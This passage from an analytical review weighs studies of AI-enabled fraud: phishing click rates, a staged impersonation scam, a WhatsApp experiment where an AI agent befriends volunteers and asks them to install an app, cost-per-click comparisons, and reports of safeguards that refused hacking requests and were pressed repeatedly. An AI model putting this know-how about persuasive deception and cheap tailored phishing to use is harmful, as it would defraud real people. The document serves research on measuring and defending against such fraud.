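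Brachten also found that emails tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual, and suggested that too much personal detail made some people suspicious. A ranking of the emails by clicks alone would not show who became suspicious after opening the link.

### A false government agency on the telephone

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a test using a scam closer to what many older victims face. The researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area who belonged to a long-running study of ageing and had an average age of almost 86. Posing as the agency, they warned participants by letter, email and telephone of suspicious activity on a file connected to their Social Security and Medicare benefits.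 The callers were human, so the results are not evidence about AI, but the study shows how much a result depends on the step researchers choose to count.

| Step | Share of the 644 people |
|---|---|
| Answered a call or rang the agency | 31.5% |
| Counted as a "conversion" | 16.4% |
| Gave personal information | 12% |
| Gave the last four digits of their Social Security number | about 5% |

The study's main result, 16.4%, includes people who simply talked to the caller without expressing any doubt. Only about three in ten of the people counted gave the digits, and a real fraudster would still have had to turn those digits into money.

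People who rang the agency were more likely to count as conversions (12 of 17) than those who only answered a call (94 of 186). By contrast, only eight of the 223 people with a usable email address (3.6%) clicked on the link. People with email may have differed from the rest, but a study that relied on clicks would have made this group look fairly safe.

Yu and colleagues think their figures are too low, because the caller did not use the high-pressure tactics of real fraudsters and the agency was fictitious. That is plausible for people who were wavering, but pressure might also make others suspicious enough to hang up, so the size of the correction is unknown.

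The data also allow a rough test of whether the stopping point reflects real victimisation. Of the people who counted as conversions, 6.7% said they had been victims of fraud before. The figure was 12.6% for those who spoke to the caller but were sceptical, and 8.5% for those who never spoke to the caller. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

The one comparison with real fraud gives no sign that people who fell for the staged scam had fallen for real ones more often. The measure may still be useful, because only seven people in the conversion group reported past fraud, and Yu and colleagues argue that victims often forget fraud, fail to notice it or feel too ashamed to admit it. Fraud may also teach people to be sceptical, which would explain why past victims were most common among the sceptics.

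### Why a scammer may want fewer replies

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that scammers may not want p to be as high as possible, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Of the scam emails in one online collection, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and a further 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so naming it seems a strange choice for anyone who wants replies.

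Herley's answer is that replies are expensive. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up hours of a scammer's time, and most of them never pay. Herley calls a target "viable" only if the scammer ends up with a profit. A stolen banking password does not count if the scammer cannot move the money irreversibly. If a viable target brings a net gain of G and each failed attempt costs C, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the share of viable targets is greater than

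C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of targets are viable, for example, the gain from each would have to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure for the scammer to profit. An absurd email helps because sceptical people ignore it, so a higher share of those who reply are viable targets. Herley thinks a more plausible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but bring in less profit.

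Another invented example shows how this can happen. Each victim pays $2,000, and each conversation costs the scammer $50 in labour.

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $50 per conversation | Profit at $1 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | –$10,000 | $39,000 |
| Absurd | 100 | 10 (10%) | $15,000 | $19,900 |

At $50 per conversation, the break-even share is 2.5%. The plausible email falls short of that, so it loses money despite getting ten times as many replies. In a truncated-harm study that stopped at the reply, it would look ten times as dangerous, even though most of the people counted as successes would only waste a real scammer's time.

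Herley supports the argument with a mathematical model, not data on scammers' profits. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the argument is nearly a tautology and that victims fall for these stories because of particular biases, not general gullibility. Either explanation could account for the same emails.

Some separate evidence suggests that scammers try not to waste time. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system in which a language model poses as a victim, found that Nigerian scammers use the code word "alaye" early in a chat to identify other fraudsters. This fits Herley's premise that conversations take time and effort, but it does not show that anyone writes absurd emails on purpose.

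If a model takes over the conversations, as in the last column of the table, time-wasters cost the scammer very little and the plausible email becomes the more profitable one. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan made this point in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023), writing that testing whether AI emails attract more clicks "misses the real risk", because scams are limited by the work of persuading people after they reply. A subtler scammer could also deceive people who would never have believed the Nigerian story.

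If they are right, AI makes a high response rate more valuable to scammers. Click studies may therefore become more relevant as models take over more of the work, although these studies would still not measure what AI does after the click.

### Choosing a stopping point and checking it

The most informative stopping point comes after the AI has completed most of its tasks but before the victim has lost anything, and it varies with the type of fraud.

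For phishing that aims to steal passwords, the best stopping point is the entry of a valid password. Clicks are an acceptable substitute when researchers compare messages that lead to the same page. For telephone scams, giving away real personal information is stronger evidence than reading out an invented password or staying on the line. In romance-baiting, a click or a first reply comes too early. Installing a harmless app comes late enough, but it costs the participant no money, and nobody has measured how many people who would install an app would also send money. A participant's offer to send their own money would be better evidence than any of these.

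Even if a participant offered money, the average loss, L, would still be unknown, because victims of romance-baiting often pay more than once. Estimates of L will have to come from real cases.

Researchers could learn more from their existing studies by recording every step each participant takes. If 40% of the people who click on a human-written email enter a valid password, but only 20% of those who click on an AI-written one do, Prentice's condition has failed and the click rates exaggerate AI's effect. If the shares are similar, the click rates are easier to trust as a measure of that effect, provided the groups are large enough to reveal a real difference. This test can't show whether the groups differ after the last step the researchers observe.

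Researchers need records of real fraud to check the remaining steps. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 people whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams, and linked their answers to mail fraud incidents that the US Postal Inspection Service observed in 2022 and 2023. Researchers could similarly link volunteers' responses to a staged scam to fraud records, with their consent, and see whether those who fell for it lost more money in later years. They would then not have to rely on people's memories, as Yu and colleagues did.

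A link of that kind would show that the stopping point identifies vulnerable people, but not that a message or model that gets more people to that point also causes greater losses. Arrhythmias did predict deaths, and the heart drug did reduce arrhythmias, but it did not reduce deaths. To test for greater losses, researchers would need records from several real campaigns, some with AI and some without, showing how many people replied, how many paid and how much they lost. Police who seize a scam operation's computers might find conversations alongside payment records. Researchers could use these to estimate q separately for AI and human scammers, as Burger could estimate it from Milgram's participants.

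## Do participants behave like real victims?

Researchers often describe their results as a lower bound, meaning that real criminals would do at least as well. Czybik and colleagues make this claim about the 10% click rate for AI-written spear phishing in Braunschweig. They point to the advance warning, the university's regular training and the limits of their AI, which read only the first five search results for each person. These factors probably did reduce clicks, but other features of a study can raise its results. The claim holds only if those features have a smaller effect than the ones that reduce clicks.

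A study can understate how many people would click and still overstate how much AI contributes, for example if a warning protects participants better from ordinary phishing than from the AI's emails.

### Advance warning and training

Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs as evidence that the warning reduced clicks. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned the ministry's 184 working units, with 10,929 employees, to four groups in *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019). One group received three emails with illustrated advice on phishing. Another received a fake phishing email, followed by an explanation the same day. A third received both, and the fourth received neither. In December 2015, everyone received a message that their mailbox was full, with a link to a page for entering their password.

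| Preparation | Clicked | Entered a password | Share of clickers who entered a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 33% | 22% | 68% |
| Advice | about 26% | 16% | 64% |
| Earlier fake email | about 24% | 14% | 58% |
| Both | about 24% | 13% | 54% |

The fake email still had an effect 40 days later. The true effects may be larger than those in the table, because one division announced online that the first email was a fake, alerting staff who were supposed to be unprepared. Without that division, and after adjustment for age and other differences, the fake email reduced clicks by 12 percentage points instead of 8.

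Ministry employees without preparation clicked 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as those with it. Applying that ratio to Braunschweig's click rate of 10.4% of delivered emails gives a rate of 13–14% without a warning. This correction is rough because the ministry gave general advice and did not say that a test was coming, while Braunschweig staff knew to expect an exercise. Even the ministry's unprepared group could read an intranet notice saying their employer would never ask for a password. A more pointed warning can have a larger effect. In the experiment with AI callers, the most strongly warned group disclosed information less than half as often as the unwarned group.

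The warning's effect on the comparison between personal and generic emails is less clear. In Braunschweig in 2024, password messages much like the human-written generic email had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff, compared with 4.1% in the study. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees are learning to recognise such templates, although holidays and disused accounts may also explain the drop. If training mainly protects people against familiar templates, the study overstates how much tailoring would help an attacker against untrained staff.

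A laboratory study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), suggests the opposite. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, asked 214 people to sort 48 emails, half of them scams. Participants judged emails more accurately when the subject was relevant to them, although the researchers had predicted that relevance would make scams harder to spot. They suggest that people who expected scams may have been especially careful with such emails. If the staff in Braunschweig reacted the same way, the warning reduced the effect of the personal emails most, and the Braunschweig study understates the benefit of tailoring.

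Alberts and colleagues also tested a short interactive lesson on recognising scams. Participants who took it identified 81% of scams afterwards, up from 70%, but only 46% of genuine emails, down from 59%. They had become more suspicious overall without getting better at telling the two apart. A low click rate among recently trained staff may likewise reflect general caution.

### Spam filters and automatic clicks

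Real attackers would not have been exempt from the spam filter, as the researchers were in Braunschweig. The exemption probably made little difference to whether an individual email arrived, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it against their attack. It may have mattered more over the two-week campaign. Czybik and colleagues note that the repeated sender names could have given a filter a reliable signal. A real security team might also have blocked the senders after the first few reports.

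Filters had a larger effect on the test with 101 campus recruits. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that many email programs blocked the ordinary scam messages the team first tried. The team then made the text less suspicious until every program it tested accepted it. The 12% click rate for ordinary scam mail therefore comes from a message already adapted to pass filters. The original would have reached fewer people and probably drawn fewer clicks.

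Security software that opens links automatically can also inflate click rates, and would have done so in the 2008 study of real spam if the researchers had not filtered out its clicks. Czybik and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The lowest click rate in any of their groups was 3.2%, for the AI-written generic email among staff without public information. If security software treated all the emails alike, it could therefore account for at most about three percentage points of the 10.4% click rate for AI-written spear phishing. At that maximum, automatic clicks would roughly cancel out the correction for the advance warning.

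Automatic clicks can make an attack look more successful but AI's contribution look smaller. They add the same amount to the click rates for personal and generic emails, so tailoring would look less effective than it was. Among staff with public information, subtracting 3.2 points from both rates would raise the ratio of personal to generic from about 1.8 to 2.7.

### Participants who trust the study

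People who sign up for a study have reasons to cooperate that a scammer's targets do not have. The campus recruits were expecting marketing emails, so a message about research may have looked like part of what they had signed up for. Some may instead have ignored the emails, as people often do with marketing. The recruits had also supplied details that made it easy for the AI to identify the right person even when the name was common, whereas the AI in Braunschweig started with only an email address.

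The WhatsApp volunteers made a much larger commitment. Gressel and colleagues asked them to chat daily, for a total of at least an hour and three quarters with each partner. A scammer who sends a "wrong number" text has no such commitment from the target and has to persuade them to keep replying. The partners' connection to the study may also have made the volunteers more likely to comply.

The published compliance rates leave out the ten people who withdrew, though a real scammer would have lost them too. Counting them as failures lowers the share who followed the AI's request from 46% to about 31% (10 of 32), and the share who followed the human's from 18% to about 13%.

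Low stakes, as in the WhatsApp and DeepMind experiments, can raise compliance further, because people may be more careful when their savings are at risk. This is less of a problem for inbox tests, because someone who believes an email is real also believes the consequences are real.

Invented organisations can bias a study in either direction. Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants from looking up the non-profits, which removed a basic protection against fraud and probably increased donations. The fictitious US government agency in the telephone test may have had the opposite effect, because participants had never heard of it.

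### A week of text messages

The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied have several advantages over the partners in the experiment. They have much more time, and the relationship can become romantic. Many use face-swapping software for short video calls, while the experiment allowed only text. Once a victim trusts the scammer, a senior specialist takes over to get the money, whereas in the experiment the same partner befriended the volunteer and asked for the favour.

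These differences suggest that a real operation would succeed more often with the same people. But the extra time could work against an AI. Over several months it would have more chances to contradict itself or forget something important, and the victim would have more chances to mention the new friend to a relative or a bank. The agent's performance over seven days does not show that it could keep up the deception for much longer.

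### The people scammers look for

Scammers choose victims by criteria that are almost the reverse of those in a typical study. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers look for people who have money and seem lonely, eager for contact and not very sceptical. They drop people who have little to lose, reply rarely or keep raising doubts.

Most of the WhatsApp volunteers had a degree, and the researchers screened out people in severe distress. This was a sensible protection, but it probably excluded some people who were grieving or in a personal crisis, and a scammer might see them as ideal targets. The DeepMind experiments did not focus on vulnerable people either. People who are very isolated or have early dementia are also less likely to see a recruitment notice or complete an online study.

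Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a population would comply with a scam half the time and everyone else would comply 2% of the time. A study that excluded the vulnerable 5% would report a compliance rate of 2%, but the rate for the whole population would be 4.4%, and more than half of all victims would come from the excluded group. The gap would be wider if scammers targeted that group.

Someone who would believe almost any attentive stranger might send money to a human scammer as readily as to an AI, so AI would not necessarily add more to the success of scams against vulnerable people than against other people. Excluding such people may lead a study to understate the compliance rate and overstate the difference between AI and human scammers.

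### Conflicting evidence on age and trust

Correcting for missing groups is hard because researchers disagree about who is most susceptible. Employees over 45 at the Dutch ministry were about 15 percentage points more likely to click than those aged 16 to 25, after adjustment for gender, type of contract and division. In the UCLA study, younger participants recognised 74% of scams and older ones 73%, but the older group correctly identified fewer genuine emails (55% compared with 60%).

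The two studies measured different things. The UCLA participants knew that some emails were scams and had to judge each one, while the ministry's employees had to notice the danger during ordinary work. Older people may be less likely than younger people to look for scams, but just as good at spotting them when they do.

Recruitment may also explain some of the difference. Alberts and colleagues compared undergraduates with Prolific recruits who averaged 70 years old and whom they describe as relatively high functioning. The ministry study covered only working people, about 2.5% of them in the youngest group.

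Other research is also inconsistent. Alberts and colleagues cite studies in which susceptibility rises with age, one in which it falls, and others that found no clear difference. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of employees that found no clear relationship between demographics and susceptibility to phishing. Older Americans do report larger losses from fraud, with a median of $1,000 among those aged 70 and over and $550 among young adults, but that could be because they have more money to lose.

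The evidence on loneliness and trust is also mixed. Earlier studies linked loneliness to susceptibility, but Alberts and colleagues found no connection between loneliness and accuracy in sorting emails. Scammers may still have reason to look for lonely people, because loneliness may make someone want to keep talking to a stranger without making them worse at recognising a fake bank message.

In *Real or bogus*, Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang (2018) found that among business and finance staff at a large American university, less trusting people made more errors when judging whether web pages were phishing attempts. Misjudging a web page is very different from trusting a friend of several weeks, so the result does not necessarily contradict the scammers' preference for people with little scepticism. Researchers cannot assume that a trait has the same effect in every kind of fraud.

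### Differences between countries and workplaces

DeepMind's experiments show that applying results from one population to another is risky. Akbulut and colleagues compared four outcomes in three subject areas. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12.

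These tests combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had only read the cards. They therefore show that Indian participants changed their views or committed money at different rates, but not whether the AI affected them differently. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied between countries. Researchers would need to compare the AI and card groups within each country to find out whether AI is more persuasive in India. But even the combined results show that a compliance rate from Britain is a poor predictor of the rate in India.

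Workplaces can differ just as much. About 33% of unprepared employees at the Dutch ministry clicked on a generic email about their mailbox, while 4.1% of staff in Braunschweig clicked on a generic email about a password. If the warning in Braunschweig worked as well as the ministry's advice, it would explain a factor of only about 1.3 or 1.4 of this eightfold difference. The rest is too large to be explained by biases within one study, and must come from the people, the messages, the ten years or so between the tests, or other differences.

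### Which results are lower bounds?

The claim is most convincing for Braunschweig, and only for click rates among similar university staff. Czybik and colleagues also describe the 24% click rate for human-written spear phishing as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. There is little reason to accept this, since the human author spent only seven minutes on each person, and a more patient human or a better model could exceed that rate.

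| Study | Main result | Is it a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig staff | 10.4% of delivered AI-written spear phishing emails drew a click | Probably, for similar staff without a warning. Not for other workplaces or for the advantage of tailoring. |
| Campus recruits | 54% clicked on fully AI-written emails | No. They expected emails and had supplied details that helped the AI. |
| Older volunteers in California | 11% clicked on at least one AI-written email | Unclear. They knew they were in an email study, which could have made them either careful or cooperative, and isolated people were probably missing. |
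| WhatsApp volunteers | 46% agreed to install the AI's app | No, for strangers whom a scammer contacts. Possibly, for the receptive people whom scammers keep talking to. |
| DeepMind participants | Up to 62% staked a small bonus after talking to the AI | No. The stakes were low, and staking the money was not clearly a mistake. |

Researchers could measure many of these biases instead of guessing their direction. Baillon and colleagues, for example, randomly varied advance preparation. A repeat of the WhatsApp study could pay half the volunteers for chatting daily and let the others stop replying without losing any money. The difference in compliance between the two groups, counting everyone who dropped out, would show how much of the AI's success depended on the obligation to keep talking.

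## How much of the effect is due to AI?

A success rate is evidence of uplift only when researchers can compare it with the rate in a group that differs only in the use of AI. The tests on older Californians and on volunteers who took calls from an AI had no comparison group. Other studies had one, but it usually differed in other ways too, such as the recipients, the subject of the message or the skill of the human competitor.

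### Who received which email in Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues report that AI-written spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. But only staff with public profiles could receive spear phishing, and they received just 547 of the 3,653 generic emails that arrived (15%). Staff without profiles had a lower click rate on generic emails (3.6%) than staff with profiles, perhaps because more of them rarely open their university mailbox.

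The table shows how much the ratio shrinks for each generic email when the comparison includes only people with profiles. AI-written spear phishing had a click rate of 10.4%. All rates are percentages of delivered emails.

| Generic email | Click rate, all recipients | Ratio | Click rate, recipients with profiles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written staff survey | 3.7% | 2.8 | 6.8% | 1.5 (0.96–2.4) |
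| Human-written password reset | 4.1% | 2.5 | 4.9% | 2.1 (1.2–3.5) |
| Both combined | 3.9% | 2.6 | 5.9% | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) |

Spear phishing appears to bring 6.4 extra clicks per hundred emails when the comparison includes everyone, but 4.5 when it includes only people with profiles, so about 30% of the apparent effect came from the choice of recipients. Czybik and colleagues write that an attacker can achieve a 2.74-fold increase "for users with public information", but in their data the increase for those users is 1.8-fold.

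The relevant row of the table depends on what the offender would have done without AI. Someone who already sends thousands of fake password resets would gain about a factor of two. The first row is more relevant to someone who already uses AI to write mass email and is deciding whether to tailor it. That gain is smaller, and chance could explain it (p = 0.06). The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4o wrote the generic email and the researchers picked the best of three drafts, while a smaller model wrote the tailored emails and nobody chose between versions.

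The subjects of the emails also differed. The generic messages were about a password and a survey, whereas the tailored ones were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements. Academics might open even an impersonal conference invitation more readily than a password notice, and the staff had already seen fake password resets in earlier training. In the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, the topic mattered more than whether a human or an AI had written the message.

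Part of this effect is due to the AI, which chose a suitable sender and subject for each person. But a human could have guessed that university staff respond to conference invitations and sent everyone the same one. Adding a group that received such an invitation, without personal details, would show how much the tailoring contributes. Until someone runs that test, the factor of 1.8 measures the combined effect of the personal details and the better-chosen subject.

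The comparison between human and AI spear phishing is fairer. Czybik and colleagues drew the 100 recipients of human-written emails at random from the same pool, and the human author had the same information and the same invented senders. The human emails had a click rate of 24.2%, more than twice the AI's. However, a single senior researcher wrote all of them, so the result shows only how the AI compared with that person. Sending more of that person's emails would not show how a typical criminal would have done. Francia and colleagues avoided this problem by using 99 human authors, but these were students with some training in phishing.

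### Two apps and six hours of training

The WhatsApp study has a similar flaw in its most quoted result. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, as Gressel and colleagues mention in a footnote. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the app and its pretext. A volunteer who never plays phone games might have refused the human's suggestion however much they liked the person, and a busy volunteer might have welcomed help getting organised.

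No analysis of the existing data can determine whether the gap between 46% and 18% is due to the recommender or the app, because the AI never recommended the puzzle app and the humans never recommended the other one. The researchers could have avoided this problem by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers. The trust scores are less affected, since the questions were about the partner and not the app.

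The human partners were also beginners with only six hours of training, whereas a good deal of engineering had gone into the AI partner. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, and that many are desperate because they are held in forced labour. The human result therefore probably underestimates what a syndicate achieves.

The experiment is good evidence that a carefully built agent can win more trust than briefly trained amateurs, but much weaker evidence that AI would outperform an experienced scammer. The comparison with amateurs is relevant to syndicates, which also take on people with no experience and give them a script, although insiders describe weeks of training.

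### Three cents or seven minutes

An offender does not need AI to be more convincing than a person if it is cheap enough. For a given budget, the number of clicks is

clicks = budget × click rate ÷ cost per email

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 tailored emails, or about three cents each. This included an estimated $100 to rent a graphics processor and $20 for web searches. The human author took seven minutes per email, or nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. The researchers put no price on this time, so the table uses an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

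| | AI | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.03 | $3.50 |
| Click rate (share of emails sent) | 10% | 24% |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | $14.60 |
| Emails for $99 | 3,300 | 28 |
| Clicks for $99 | about 330 | about 7 |

The AI's emails were less than half as persuasive as the human-written ones, but they brought in almost 50 times as many clicks per dollar. If people who clicked on either kind of email were equally likely to lose money afterwards, the AI's emails would also produce almost 50 times as many victims per dollar. The wage matters little, because a person would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the AI's cost per click.

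The three cents exclude the cost of building the system, choosing the models and registering domains. The researchers also read every email before sending it, which a careful criminal might want to do too. If setting up the system cost $3,000, the AI would become cheaper only after about 210 clicks, or about 2,100 emails. Writing by hand could still be the better choice for a small campaign.

Hand-written emails would also be better when targets are few and valuable. An offender who wants to reach the 20 people who can authorise payments at a company could expect about five clicks from hand-written emails and two from AI-written ones. The $70 saved by using AI would not justify the lost clicks.

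Czybik and colleagues argue that AI spear phishing is attractive because one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's network, but their figures don't support this argument very well. If recipients click independently, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one click needs about 11 hand-written emails, 28 AI-written ones or 50 generic ones. A skilled person can write 11 emails in under 80 minutes, and anybody can send 50 copies of a fake password reset, so getting one click at a large university was easy before AI. Low cost matters much more to criminals who attack hundreds of organisations, or who need many victims because each one brings in little money.

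### Giving AI to the attacker

All of these experiments vary what the target receives. The other way to measure uplift is to recruit people to play the attacker, give AI to a random half of them and see who does better. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such experiments should become a standard part of AI safety testing. They measure what they call harmful capability uplift as a ratio:

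U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference. If people can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new threat.

The recommended design has at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, AI alone, and people working with AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The main fraud studies rarely include all three.

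| Study and outcome | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus recruits: clicked | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Braunschweig staff: clicked | 24% | 10% | Not tested |
| Text messages: would intend to click | 21% | 28% | Not tested |
| WhatsApp volunteers: agreed to install an app | 18% | 46% | Not tested |

Only the study of campus recruits allows a calculation of U, which comes to 1.04, with a wide margin of error. For the WhatsApp study, dividing 46% by 18% gives 2.6, but that ratio measures the effect of replacing a person with AI rather than giving a person AI to use.

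Vaccaro and colleagues consider the ratio useful partly because it has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks and measures. Such comparisons need caution because the ratio can vary greatly with the measure. In the Braunschweig figures, the AI was 0.4 times as effective as the human author per email and nearly 50 times as effective per dollar. Both ratios are correct, so reporting only one would mislead readers.

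### A trial with would-be hackers

The closest large example of an attacker-side trial is about hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes an experiment that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three simulated end-to-end attacks. Only half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

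AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The novices gained most on the early questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped at every step. Safeguards led the AI to refuse a request from half of the participants who had it, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The study therefore measured the uplift from a model with its safeguards in place, and a criminal who got around them might gain more.

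A statistically non-significant result does not show that uplift is small. With about 78 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can reach 16 points either way, and is larger for novices alone. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim no meaningful uplift first state how large an effect would worry them, then test whether the data rule it out.

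In any case, newer AI has made the trial out of date. Four weeks after RAND published it, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April 2026 had made hacking capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. Their study compared AI agents with humans. Once an agent can carry out most of an attack alone, a novice's ability to use a chatbot's advice matters less.

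### Two standards of proof

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence of uplift should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects because early false positives can set a bad precedent for a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger. They keep the 0.05 threshold, want samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks.

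The choice of significance threshold affects how one reads the fraud studies. The WhatsApp volunteers' higher trust in the AI (p = 0.007) meets the usual threshold but narrowly misses the stricter one. Among people with profiles in the Braunschweig study, the advantage of AI spear phishing over the two generic emails combined meets both thresholds (p = 0.001), but its advantage over the AI-written generic email alone meets neither.

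A company deciding whether to release a model has reason to prefer the standard of Vaccaro and colleagues, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. For someone who wants to know how much AI has added to fraud, the range of plausible effects is more useful, and both papers recommend reporting it. For the Braunschweig staff with profiles, that range is 2 to 7 extra clicks per hundred delivered emails.

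### No such trial for fraud

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly gives AI to would-be fraudsters. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, one concerns hacking and none concerns fraud. The AI Security Institute's test of fraud advice asked experts to judge what a web search would find, instead of testing people who had only a web search.

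The hacking results are a poor guide to how much AI helps fraudsters. Hacking requires technical skills that most people lack, so a model can enable novices to do it. Writing a deceptive email or befriending a stranger takes no technical training, and fraudsters are more likely to lack time, fluency in the victim's language or the patience to keep several conversations going.

A trial of AI-enabled fraud could give a few dozen inexperienced people the same number of hours and the same list of volunteer targets, but give only half of the people access to AI. The outcome would be the number of targets who complied per hour of work, which reflects both how persuasive the attackers are and how many targets they can reach. Researchers would have to analyse the results by attacker, because one gifted talker might persuade 15 of 20 targets, and those 15 successes would not be independent.

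Keeping the control group from using AI would be difficult. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that participants may use a model without permission and recommends monitoring for this. Researchers should also keep the model version fixed, since an update partway through would change the treatment. They should decide in advance how to group participants by their experience with AI, because someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from an hour with one.

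### What insiders say about AI

Interviews with people who have worked in the scam industry give some idea of how real offenders use AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of these insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers and 30 held other positions, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers started asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 said that workers accessed it through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

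Workers mainly used ChatGPT to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, to write replies to a victim's recent messages, and to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. Less commonly, syndicates used AI to vary their opening messages or tried using it to help one worker run several conversations at once. An AI specialist at one syndicate said that "it saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing".

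The 34 interviews do not show that every scammer uses AI. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample is not random, and several people may have described the same compounds. To protect the interviewees, the researchers took notes instead of recording. Still, such complete agreement among people in different roles would be unlikely if AI were rare in these operations.

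The WhatsApp study compared an AI agent with a human partner, but the interviews indicate that a fairer comparison would be with a worker who already uses ChatGPT, since that is a scammer's real alternative to a fully automated agent. The agent's advantage in persuasion might be smaller over such a worker. The combined effect of today's tools might be larger if the baseline were a worker in 2021 with no language model.

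Translation is probably the biggest gap in the experiments. A worker who knows no Portuguese could never have kept up a friendship with a Brazilian unaided, so the uplift from AI, in the terms of Vaccaro and colleagues, would be infinite if online translators had not existed before ChatGPT. But the output of those translators may not have been fluent enough to sustain weeks of intimacy. The volunteers in the WhatsApp study all reported being proficient in English, so the study could not measure this benefit.

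Gressel and colleagues heard reports of AI making the first contact with victims, but none of AI handling the whole friendship or the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was the low cost of trafficked labour. This fits the calculation for Braunschweig, where a person would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the AI's cost per click. Forced labour may cost a syndicate little more than food, lodging and guards, and a weeks-long friendship uses far more of a model's time than one email. The obstacle may not last, since models have been getting cheaper to use and police raids threaten compounds more than software.

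People also still handle the most profitable step, the final extraction of money. According to insiders, syndicates reserve it for their senior specialists and consider it too important to leave to a machine, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even if AI takes over the earlier stages. If so, AI will affect losses mainly by bringing the specialists more victims, or victims who trust them more, and the number of specialists could limit how much a syndicate gains.

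### Why official loss figures cannot isolate AI's share

Official statistics now include a figure for AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI labelled 22,364 of them as related to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. Reported losses across all complaints came to $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, up from $4.9 billion.

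| Type of crime | Total reported losses | Losses labelled as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

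The share of losses labelled as AI-related, about 4%, is a poor measure of the losses AI causes, because the label depends on what victims report and a victim can rarely tell whether a model polished or translated a message. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The interviews suggest that AI is involved in far more losses than victims report. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the FBI attributes most of this crime to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If the compounds there use ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 insiders described, AI played some part in most of those losses.

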